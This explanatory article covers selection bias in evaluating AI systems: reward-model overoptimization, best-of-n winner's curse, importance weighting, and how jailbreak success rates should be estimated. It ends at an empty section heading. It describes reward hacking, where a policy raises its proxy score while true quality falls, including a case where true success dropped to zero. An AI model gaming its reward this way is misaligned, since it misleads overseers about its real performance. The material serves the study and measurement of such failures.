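# Selection bias when AI systems are evaluated on data their own optimization produced

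## What is being estimated, and from which data

Selection bias is error in an estimate that arises when the process supplying the data favors some cases over others. A midday telephone poll has it because people at work do not pick up. Evaluations of AI systems often have it because of optimization, a less familiar cause. Developers train language models toward outputs that score high on some measure, or draw many outputs and keep the one with the best score. Testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave. If the results of this optimization also serve as the test data, or if the test data predate it, the measured accuracy or failure rate can differ widely from the quantity readers think it represents.

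Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a simple example in which a model's outputs are points on a plane and a formula with many peaks and dips gives each point its true reward. They drew pairs of points from the model, marked the better point in each pair, and trained a small neural network, the reward model, to reproduce those rankings. It ranked the original model's points well. They then trained a new model to earn high scores from that network. As the new model's outputs moved to other parts of the plane, the network ranked them less and less accurately, and their true reward rose at first and then fell. Testing the network only on the original model's points would not have revealed its loss of accuracy.

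Language models show the same pattern. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize forum posts and measured the reward model's accuracy on the summaries those models wrote at each stage of training. Under a standard training method, accuracy fell toward 50%, or chance, as the summarizing model moved away from its starting point. On a set of chatbot requests, one model beat the reference answers 37.8% of the time before training and 26.9% afterwards, but on the summaries the same method raised the win rate of a model of the same size from 27.3% to 66.9%.

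### The basic terms

In a hypothetical example, a company's language model summarizes forum posts. Four out of five summaries are plain, and one in five is padded with sentences that add nothing.

A *policy* is a model treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. For example, the company's policy assigns probability 0.8 to a plain summary and 0.2 to a padded one. The *reference policy* is the policy before optimization, and it usually generated the outputs that people labeled. A *preference pair* consists of two summaries of the same post and a person's judgment of which is better.

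A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to give any single output a score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts a difference in scores into a probability, so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any constant to all the scores for one post would not change any predicted preference, so a raw score is meaningful only relative to other scores for that post. The score is a proxy for the *true reward*, the quality people care about. The true reward of a summary can't be observed directly, so experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place, as Ackermann and colleagues did in their language experiments. In mathematics, an exact check of the answer can serve the same purpose.

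Suppose the company's reward model scores padded summaries about 2.2 points above plain ones, perhaps because the longer summary in a labeled pair often covered more of the post. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, users get a padded summary whenever at least one of the four drafts is padded, which happens 59% of the time.

*Reinforcement learning* against a reward model changes the policy itself by sampling outputs, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Trainers usually subtract a penalty based on the new policy's *KL divergence* from the reference policy. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, measured in nats. If the reference policy pads 20% of its summaries and the new policy pads 70%, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8)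 + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 nats.

A coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Zhao derives the policy that does best under this penalty. It gives each output its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If we ignore smaller differences in score within each kind of summary, the company's share of padded summaries rises from 20% to about 70% at β = 1, and to 95% at β = 0.5.

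*Overoptimization* means continuing to optimize the proxy score after the true reward has stopped rising or begun to fall. In one of Ono and colleagues' summarization experiments, the gold score peaked at roughly 100 nats and then dropped while the proxy score kept rising. *On-policy* data are outputs from the policy under evaluation, and *off-policy* data are outputs from any other policy.

In safety testing, *red teaming* means attacking a model to draw out behavior that its developer forbids. A *behavioral audit* means running the model through scenarios to look for misconduct such as deception. In both, a *judge* (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether an output counts as a success or a failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of red-team goals that the judge marks as met, under a stated rule for counting repeated attempts.

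### Naming the estimand

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a medical trial. Three-year survival under the standard treatment and two-year survival under a new one may both be measured accurately, but comparing them is not a sound way to choose a treatment because they are different quantities.

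They argue that red teamers often compare the success rates of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests. If one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, whether the first is the better attack depends on what the two figures estimate. To know that, a tester has to specify which harmful requests count and in what proportions, what makes a response a success, and what resources and information the attacker has. The judge that scores the responses only approximates the success criterion, often poorly.

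*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as how often it ranks a pair of outputs the same way as the true reward, for pairs drawn from a stated distribution. Without a stated distribution, "the reward model's accuracy" has no definite meaning.

Suppose the company's reward model ranks 90% of plain pairs correctly but only 50% of padded pairs. To keep to these two cases, suppose also that the summaries in each test pair are either both plain or both padded, and that the share of padded pairs matches the share of padded summaries the policy writes. The old policy pads 20% of its summaries, so the reward model's accuracy on them is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The new policy pads 70%, so the same reward model's accuracy falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%.

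### Three routes to a wrong number

Optimization can make a reported number differ from its estimand in three main ways. The test data may come from before the optimization, while the claim is about the policy after it. The same score may be used both to select an output and to evaluate it. Or someone may search for failures (or successes) and then treat the search's yield as the rate at which they occur. The examples in the table are invented but not unusual.

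| Route | Reward modeling | Red teaming | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test data | A developer measures accuracy on the old model's answers and quotes it for the new model | A tester replays last year's attacks against a newly trained model | An auditor vouches for a new release on the strength of the previous release's transcripts |
| Reused score | The reward that trained the policy also serves as proof that the policy improved | One judge picks the best of 50 responses and then rules on whether it succeeded | An auditing model's suspicion score picks the transcripts and also supplies their severity |
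| Search yield read as a rate | A team hunts for answers that the reward model overrates and reports the share it finds as the error rate | A tester reports the success rate of the strongest prompts as the risk from a typical user | Ten bad transcripts in 1,000 steered conversations become "1% of conversations" |

The company's 82% comes from old test data. A reward model's quality can differ between the policy that generated its data and the optimized policy, a mismatch Zhao calls the "reward-model generalization gap". More labels on the old policy's outputs will not necessarily close this gap. Ackermann and colleagues show that when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the old policy's outputs is generally not the best fit to the new policy's, even with unlimited data. The choice of prompts also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured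 accuracy on a public benchmark instead of on the training prompts, and it recommends evaluating reward models on prompts close to those used in training.

Training is designed to raise the score it optimizes, so when that score is reused for evaluation, a rise in it is weak evidence of improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run whose training reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of held-out questions with an exactly matching answer fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the training signal came from a critic, a network that predicts whether an output will pass a check. The critic's average value on the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 on a log-odds scale, where 3 already means roughly a 95%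 chance of success. The true success rate of the same batch fell from 78% to zero.

Red teamers can use the same score to select responses and evaluate them, even without training a model. Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses to 100 harmful prompts and kept the top response for each. In one version, a separate scorer chose the response and the judge evaluated it; in the other, the judge did both. When the judge chooses, it finds a success whenever it would count any of the samples as one, even mistakenly, so the success rate on the same samples is at least as high as when a separate scorer chooses. Choosing by a noisy score also inflates the winner's score, an effect called the winner's curse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing a trained policy with independent measures as well as the reward model that trained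 it.

As for search, suppose the company's model invents a fact in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary summaries, but in 1 of 5 when the post contains contradictory dates. A tester who discovers this weakness and sends 100 such posts will see about 20 failures. That 20% rate is correct for those posts but 200 times the rate for ordinary ones. Sending another thousand such posts would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the ordinary rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with rare events, similarly distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data would close from gaps that it would not.

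### The bias has no fixed sign

Optimization can make a system look better or worse than it is. The company's reward model scores 82% on old test data, when the relevant figure is 62%. A tester who looked for its errors by testing only padded pairs would report 50%, which is too low for either policy. Old test data can also understate accuracy. If training had moved the policy to 95% plain summaries, accuracy would have risen to 88%, above the 82% measured on the old data.

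Searching for hard cases can lower a test score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be a harder test of reward models than the widely used RewardBench. For the factuality questions, for example, they instructed some of the answering models to make subtle errors. Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new test. Part of that drop comes from the format, since the new test mostly asks for the one right answer out of four, while the old one offered two answers, so the expected score from guessing falls from 50% to 25%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would get 80% with two options and 70% with four. The harder material presumably accounts for much of the rest of the drop. Neither score measures the error rate on a particular policy's everyday outputs.

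The lower score may still be correct and useful. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from one fixed policy, and the benchmark score correlated with the results at 0.87. The score predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Among 17 reward models, those with decent scores and those with good scores led to similar results, and some top scorers did badly when they started from a different base model than the policy had.

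Old data sometimes mislead very little. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) kept a critic fixed, trained policies against it, and re-applied it to each policy's own outputs. Over 310 training steps, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend in any of the healthy runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the true correctness of all 25,600 samples in each run and found that the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Estimates therefore don't always become less accurate on a new policy's outputs, but the risk needs checking. Both papers could check because they had answer keys for those outputs, which someone grading summaries would not have.

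### Importance weighting

When labels exist only for the old policy's outputs, an identity connects them to the new policy. For any quantity f that depends on the output y,

average of f(y) under the new policy = average of w(y) × f(y) under the old policy, where w(y) = new probability of y ÷ old probability of y.

The ratio w is the *importance weight*. The two sides are equal because the average on the right multiplies each term by its old probability, which cancels the denominator of w and leaves the new probability.

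In an example with 100 labeled pairs from the company's old policy, f is 1 when the reward model ranks a pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

| | Plain pairs | Padded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old policy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Importance weight | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| Correct rankings in the old data | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct rankings after weighting | 27 | 35 |

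The weighted total is 62 out of 100, which is the new policy's accuracy, obtained without labeling any new summaries. This assumes that the reward model is exactly as accurate on the new policy's padded pairs as on the old policy's.

In practice the two outputs of a pair are separate draws from the policy, so the weight of the pair is the product of two ratios, as Ackermann and colleagues derive. A pair of padded summaries would therefore count 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25 times. The labeler's verdict cancels out of the ratio, assuming that people's preference between two given summaries does not depend on which policy wrote them. The identity also requires the old policy to give some probability to every output the new policy can produce. Language models meet that condition in principle, because they give every possible string a probability above zero, however small.

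## How choosing by a noisy score inflates the chosen output's score

A score can be right on average across all outputs and still be too high, on average, for the output chosen because it scored highest. Suppose the company's model drafts 16 summaries of one post and the company publishes the draft with the highest score. To isolate the effect, suppose also that the reward model no longer favors padding. Each draft's score is now its true reward plus an unrelated error, and the reward and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error of a randomly picked draft averages zero, but the published draft's error is positive on average because a positive error makes a draft more likely to get the highest score.

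### The best of 16 drafts

Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The winning score therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

Only part of that is true reward. When rewards and errors are both normal, the expected true reward behind a given score is

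E[true reward | score] = m + k × (score − m), where k = σ_R² ÷ (σ_R² + σ_E²).

Here m is the mean true reward, σ_R is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and σ_E is the standard deviation of the errors. The factor k is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true reward, which is one half in this example. The winner's expected true reward is therefore 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its score is error. Choosing by score produced a published summary well above the average draft, but the score shows twice the real improvement. A second grader whose errors were independent of the first's would give the same summary 1.25 on average.

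A noisier score raises the reported number but makes the chosen summary worse on average. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winning score would average 3.95, but k would fall to one fifth and the winner's expected true reward would fall to 0.79.

Smith and Winkler gave the general result in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. Suppose the estimate of every option is right on average, and a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. Since the chosen option can't be worth more than the best one, its estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The argument doesn't require errors to be normal or independent across options. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the highest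 of three standard normal estimates averages 0.85.

### How best-of-n changes the distribution

Rank everything the policy could write for a post by score, and let F be the share of outputs that score below a given one. That output beats n − 1 other draws with probability F^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one in question, so best-of-n sampling multiplies the output's original probability by

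n × F^(n−1).

Best-of-n sampling with n = 16 makes the highest-scoring output 16 times as likely and an output with a median score about 2,000 times less likely. With n = 64, 47% of selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the usual measures of a reward model average over the whole range of scores, but best-of-n sampling rarely selects from most of that range.

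The KL divergence from the original policy is the average log of this ratio over the winners, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log F). Among winners, log F averages −1/n, so

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. In the earlier example with n = 4, where users get a padded summary 59% of the time, the formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats. If all padded summaries had the same score and all plain ones had the same lower score, the true divergence would be 0.36 nats.

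For the normal example, the winner's expected score, reward and error grow with n as follows.

| n | Expected score | Expected true reward | Expected error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.55 |

The inflation keeps growing as n increases, but ever more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of log n. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a bound that also covers other ways of optimizing. If rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The same proof works for a normally distributed error. At 1.84 nats, no method of selection could inflate the company's score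 by more than 1.92, and best-of-16 inflates it by 1.25.

### Light and heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare if errors follow a normal distribution, but only uncommon if the distribution is heavy-tailed. A very high score is therefore more likely to reflect a large error when the errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose half the drafts are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. If a draft scores 5, either it is good and its error was 4, or it is bad and its error was 5. The chance that it is good depends on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. The table gives that chance for errors drawn from three standard distributions: the normal, the Laplace (whose tails shrink exponentially) and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (whose tails shrink only as a power of the error).

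| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 is almost no evidence of a high true reward, because an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99. Gui and colleagues prove the general version for true rewards with an upper limit and independent errors. As the number of drafts n grows, the chosen draft's expected true reward approaches the maximum under normal errors and levels off under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average for a random draft, so if best-of-n sampling helps at all, some finite n is best.

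The true reward may not start to fall until n is larger than any value a developer has tried. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, which ran to n = 512, the true reward always peaked and then declined when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Gui and colleagues also bound how many of the chosen outputs a defect at the top of the score range can change. If the defect affects only the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, it can change at most 0.16% of the chosen outputs at n = 16, but up to 63% at n = 10,000.

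Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a related result for policies under a KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). With heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the reference policy and being no better than it. Suppose one output in a billion has an error of 1,000 points. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1 point, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the reference policy. Under normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the same inflation would require a divergence of at least half a nat. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of several open reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error.

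Even when errors have light tails, a high score may not indicate a good output if the errors are larger for bad outputs. Suppose good drafts have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, as before, but bad drafts have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A draft that scores 1 is probably good, but one that scores 5 has only a 1.5% chance of being good. Gui and colleagues show that such uneven noise can make best-of-n sampling worse than picking a draft at random. In one of their simulations where this happened, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

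### Overoptimization curves

In the normal example, the score overstates the improvement, but more selection never makes the summaries worse. Early experiments with language models showed that it can. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues optimized summarizing models to different degrees against one reward model and had people compare the results with reference summaries. With more optimization, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, while the reward model's predictions kept rising.

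Asking people to judge outputs at every stage is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. They could then score every policy with both the proxy and the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the change in gold score with two formulas:

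- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). In the normal example, true reward grows roughly in proportion to d once n is large, so the α term alone would be enough. The β term measures how far real reward models fall short of this proportional growth, and it turns the curve down.

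Reinforcement learning moved further from the reference policy than best-of-n sampling did to reach the same gain or the same amount of overoptimization. A limit on KL divergence chosen for one method therefore does not suit the other. The gold score peaked at roughly 100 nats in Ono and colleagues' summarization experiment, and best-of-n sampling would need more than 10^43 drafts to reach that divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies.

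The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline is less certain than its existence.

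### What the 2026 studies add

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labeled pairs but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a model in which each response's reward is an independent normal draw, so labels give no information about responses that appear in no comparison. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and only a share p of those will suit a new prompt. The gain therefore can't exceed the best of about 2pM draws, which is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)), however large the KL budget. In this model the budget should grow like log(pM), because a smaller one leaves some of the gain unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

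They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Returns are slow under either logarithmic formula. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. They didn't test human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it's too early to use the formula to set a training budget.

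Gui and colleagues studied where the decline occurs in practice. They sorted a policy's outputs by score and computed the average true reward at each rank. Best-of-n sampling can get worse as n grows only if average true reward falls at some point as the score rises. The closer that point is to the top score, the larger n must be before the fall matters. They tested 13 reward models on five public tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on one Python programming test, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. With one of those reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With another, any selection reduced accuracy, and at n = 32 it was 17.1 points below that of a single random response.

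Overoptimization was uncommon on those tasks, though pools of 32 responses give little information about the top 1% of scores. For the six problem cases, Gui and colleagues chose a maximum n on half the data and tested it on the other half. This cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32. Their measure of the top of the curve predicted which cases would benefit from a cap, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well.

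### A simulation in which no assignment could help

The winner's curse also affects decisions about people. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the matching of refugees to cities. Resettlement agencies place refugees where there is room. Researchers had proposed training a model on past placements to predict each refugee's chance of finding a job in each city, then choosing the placements with the highest total prediction. The researchers reported employment gains of 22% to 75%, calculated from model predictions for the new placements. Bastani and colleagues call this model-based evaluation, and they found that all but two of the 55 papers they sampled on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* relied on it.

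They built a simulated version of the American program with 43 cities, using published statistics on real refugees and placements. Each simulated refugee's chance of a job was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the city. Some people were more employable and some cities had more jobs, but no city suited one person better than another. Every city filled the same number of places under any plan, so swapping two refugees left the expected number of jobs unchanged, and no policy could do better on average than random assignment.

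In each run they trained a model on 33,000 past placements, used it to assign 1,000 new refugees, and recorded the gain it predicted. They repeated this 250 times for each of three common kinds of model. Although the true gain was zero, all three kinds predicted gains. The headline figure was around 60%, well within the published range.

Importance weighting should have exposed this, but its estimates, though correct on average, varied too much to be useful. Here it can use only the outcomes of refugees whom the old process happened to send where the new policy would have sent them. If the 43 cities were of equal size, that would be only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees. Someone comparing the two methods would have seen widely varying estimates from importance weighting and a consistent gain from the other method.

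### Why the usual justifications failed

Researchers who use model-based evaluation usually defend it on one or more of four grounds: the model is accurate, past assignments were random, the model can represent the true relationship, and the policy was chosen and evaluated on separate data. Bastani and colleagues use two small examples to show that the error can remain when the model cannot represent the true relationship but the other three conditions hold, and even when all four hold.

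In the first, an outcome rises steadily with a dose between 0 and 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data from random doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line is accurate almost everywhere, but it predicts that the best dose is 1, with an outcome of 99.5% of the true maximum, when the actual outcome there is zero. Fitting a second line to fresh data gives the same line and therefore the same error.

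Unlike the line in the first example, the model in the second example can represent the true relationship. Past placements were random but sent almost everyone to city B and very few to city A. A personal trait affects employment equally in both cities. With so little data from A, the analyst can barely tell whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model then predicts better outcomes in B for people with high values of the trait and in A for people with low values, although the city makes no difference. If one standard deviation of the trait raises the outcome by b, the predicted average outcome is too high by about 0.2b. Separate data do not help here either, because ridge regression splits the effect in nearly the same way each time.

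In the 16-draft example, an independent second grader removed the inflation because the two graders' errors were unrelated. But models of the same kind, trained on similar data, tend to make the same errors. Bastani and colleagues saw this when they re-evaluated each policy with models trained on resampled data. With penalized regression, the inflation was at least as large as before. With gradient-boosted trees, it shrank but remained large. With a type of random forest, it mostly disappeared, though it persisted in other versions of the simulation.

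### Were the real gains false?

The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can report a large gain when none exists. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can't show that the published gains were false.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), some of whom made the original proposal, replied with real American data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The original model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points, from 33.7% to 46.9%. Importance weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8, and doubly robust estimates gave about 10. On newer data, a different model predicted a gain of 8.4 points, while importance weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The estimates agree fairly well,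 but the intervals are so wide that the true gains could be half those predicted.

A randomized trial is much better evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2,000 refugee cases in Switzerland. The migration authority randomly gave each case either the algorithm's recommendation or one drawn without employment predictions. Three years after placement, the algorithm had raised employment by 4.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. An earlier model-based study of Switzerland had predicted a gain of 11 points.

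Matching raised employment in the trial, but the early prediction was about twice the measured gain. The winner's curse may have contributed to the gap, but so may the trial's conditions. The authority kept nationalities balanced across cantons, placed cases one at a time, and used fewer facts about each person. The pandemic also disrupted the labor market. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the deployed model's predictions implied a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months employed, and the trial measured 3.9.

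### Shrinking the estimates

If the company multiplies its winning score of 2.50 by k = ½, it gets 1.25, the correct expected reward. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of correction, replacing each estimate with the posterior mean (the expected true value given the data) and then choosing the highest. If the assumptions behind the calculation hold, the winner's estimate is right on average.

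Shrinking the scores toward the mean corrects the winner's reported score, but it can change which draft wins only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error of standard deviation 1 shrinks to 1.0.

The main difficulty is finding k, because the scores alone give only the total variance of rewards and errors. A variance of 5 could mean rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2, or the reverse. A winning score of 3.95 would imply a true reward of 0.79 in the first case and 3.16 in the second. To tell these apart, the company needs some outputs whose true reward it knows, including some near the top of the score range. Using a single k also assumes that rewards and errors are normally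 distributed. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, a draft that scores 10 is less likely to be good than one that scores 5, but a constant k would still give the draft that scores 10 the higher estimated reward.

Shrinkage also depends on the prior, the assumption about which true values are plausible before seeing the data. In their reply, Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the winner's curse partly by pulling predictions toward the average, which they say works only if the prior is reasonable. Ridge regression also shrinks its estimates, by pulling coefficients toward zero, yet it produced the false gain in the two-city example. It corresponds to a prior under which an effect everywhere and an effect only in B are equally plausible. Its predictions would be right on average over many cases that fit this prior, but they were wrong in that example because the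 trait had no effect specific to B.

### Pessimistic selection

A more cautious rule subtracts a penalty from each score where the reward model seems unreliable, then picks the highest result. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use

adjusted score = score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure uncertainty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on responses that the policy typically writes. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, and the size of its error serves as the penalty.

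A small language model generated up to 512 responses per question. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
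| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests, even though Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K questions. On two of the tests, choosing the most typical response worked better than using the reward model at all. Much of the benefit there probably came from ignoring a poor reward model, so a better reward model might benefit less.

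The method assumes that the reward model's large errors fall on unusual responses and that the best responses are not unusual. The first assumption is false for the company's original reward model. It overrated padded summaries, and one in five of the old policy's summaries was padded. A network trained on those summaries would learn to predict padded ones well and so give them little or no penalty.

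## Why a reward model's accuracy depends on which policy wrote the test answers

To shrink or penalize a score, a developer needs to know how often the reward model errs. Developers usually judge this by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model ranks two answers correctly. The same reward model can have a different accuracy for each policy whose answers it ranks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy on a public benchmark may mislead, because during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts.

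A reward model's accuracy can fall after optimization because the policy now produces answers on which the reward model makes more errors. It can also fall because the answers have become so similar that errors of the same size reverse more of the rankings.

### Moving to answers where the model errs

The company's reward model was 82% accurate on the old policy's summaries and 62% accurate on the new policy's. Those figures assumed that the two summaries in each test pair were either both plain or both padded. If the policy writes the two summaries independently, many pairs contain one of each. Suppose the reward model still ranks 90% of plain pairs and 50% of padded pairs correctly, but only 20% of mixed pairs, because it overrates padding.

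| Padded summaries | Plain pairs | Mixed pairs | Padded pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | under 1% | 83% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 66% |
| 70% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 41% |
| 95% | under 1% | 10% | 90% | 47% |

Accuracy drops below chance while the policy writes both plain and padded summaries, then climbs back toward 50% as nearly every summary becomes padded. It rises from 41% to 47% because the policy has almost stopped writing the plain summaries that exposed the error, but the rise could be mistaken for a recovery in the reward model.

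### Answers that have become alike

Accuracy can also fall without any change in the reward model's errors. In the example of the 16 drafts, true rewards and errors were independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. Take two random drafts. The reward model ranks them correctly when the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in true reward. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and their correlation is the same as the correlation ρ between score and true reward for single drafts. The chance that their signs agree is

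accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = σ_R ÷ √(σ_R² + σ_E²).

If a reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true rewards, the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order is the angle whose cosine is ρ, divided by 180 degrees. When the true rewards and the model's errors have equal variance, ρ is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees, so accuracy is 75%. If the variance of the true rewards falls to a quarter while the errors stay the same, ρ falls to 0.45 and the angle grows to 63 degrees, which lowers accuracy to about 65%. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

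Best-of-n sampling automatically makes a reward model less accurate at comparing the answers it selects. Suppose a company collects the winners of many best-of-16 contests for the same post and tests the reward model on pairs of winners. The winners all have high scores, so their scores vary less than those of unselected answers, and the score misses much of the remaining variation in true reward. The correlation between score and true reward drops from 0.71 to about 0.48, and accuracy drops from 75% to about 66%.

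Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't necessarily have the same effect. In the normal example, the best policy at β = 1 raises the average true reward by 1 and the average error by 1, but leaves the spread of both unchanged. Accuracy stays at 75%, even though the average score rises by twice the real improvement. An error shared by all of a policy's answers cancels out when they are compared with each other, so it doesn't affect pairwise accuracy.

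Test designers can restrict the range of answer quality on purpose. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both answers are good by general standards but only one meets a particular user's stated wishes. Human graders gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those wishes and the others about 1.5, while every group averaged at least 4.3 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. In the main test the reward models did not receive the user's profile, so they could succeed only where the user's wishes overlapped with general quality. The figure therefore poorly predicts how the same models would rank answers that differ widely in quality.

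### Telling the two causes apart

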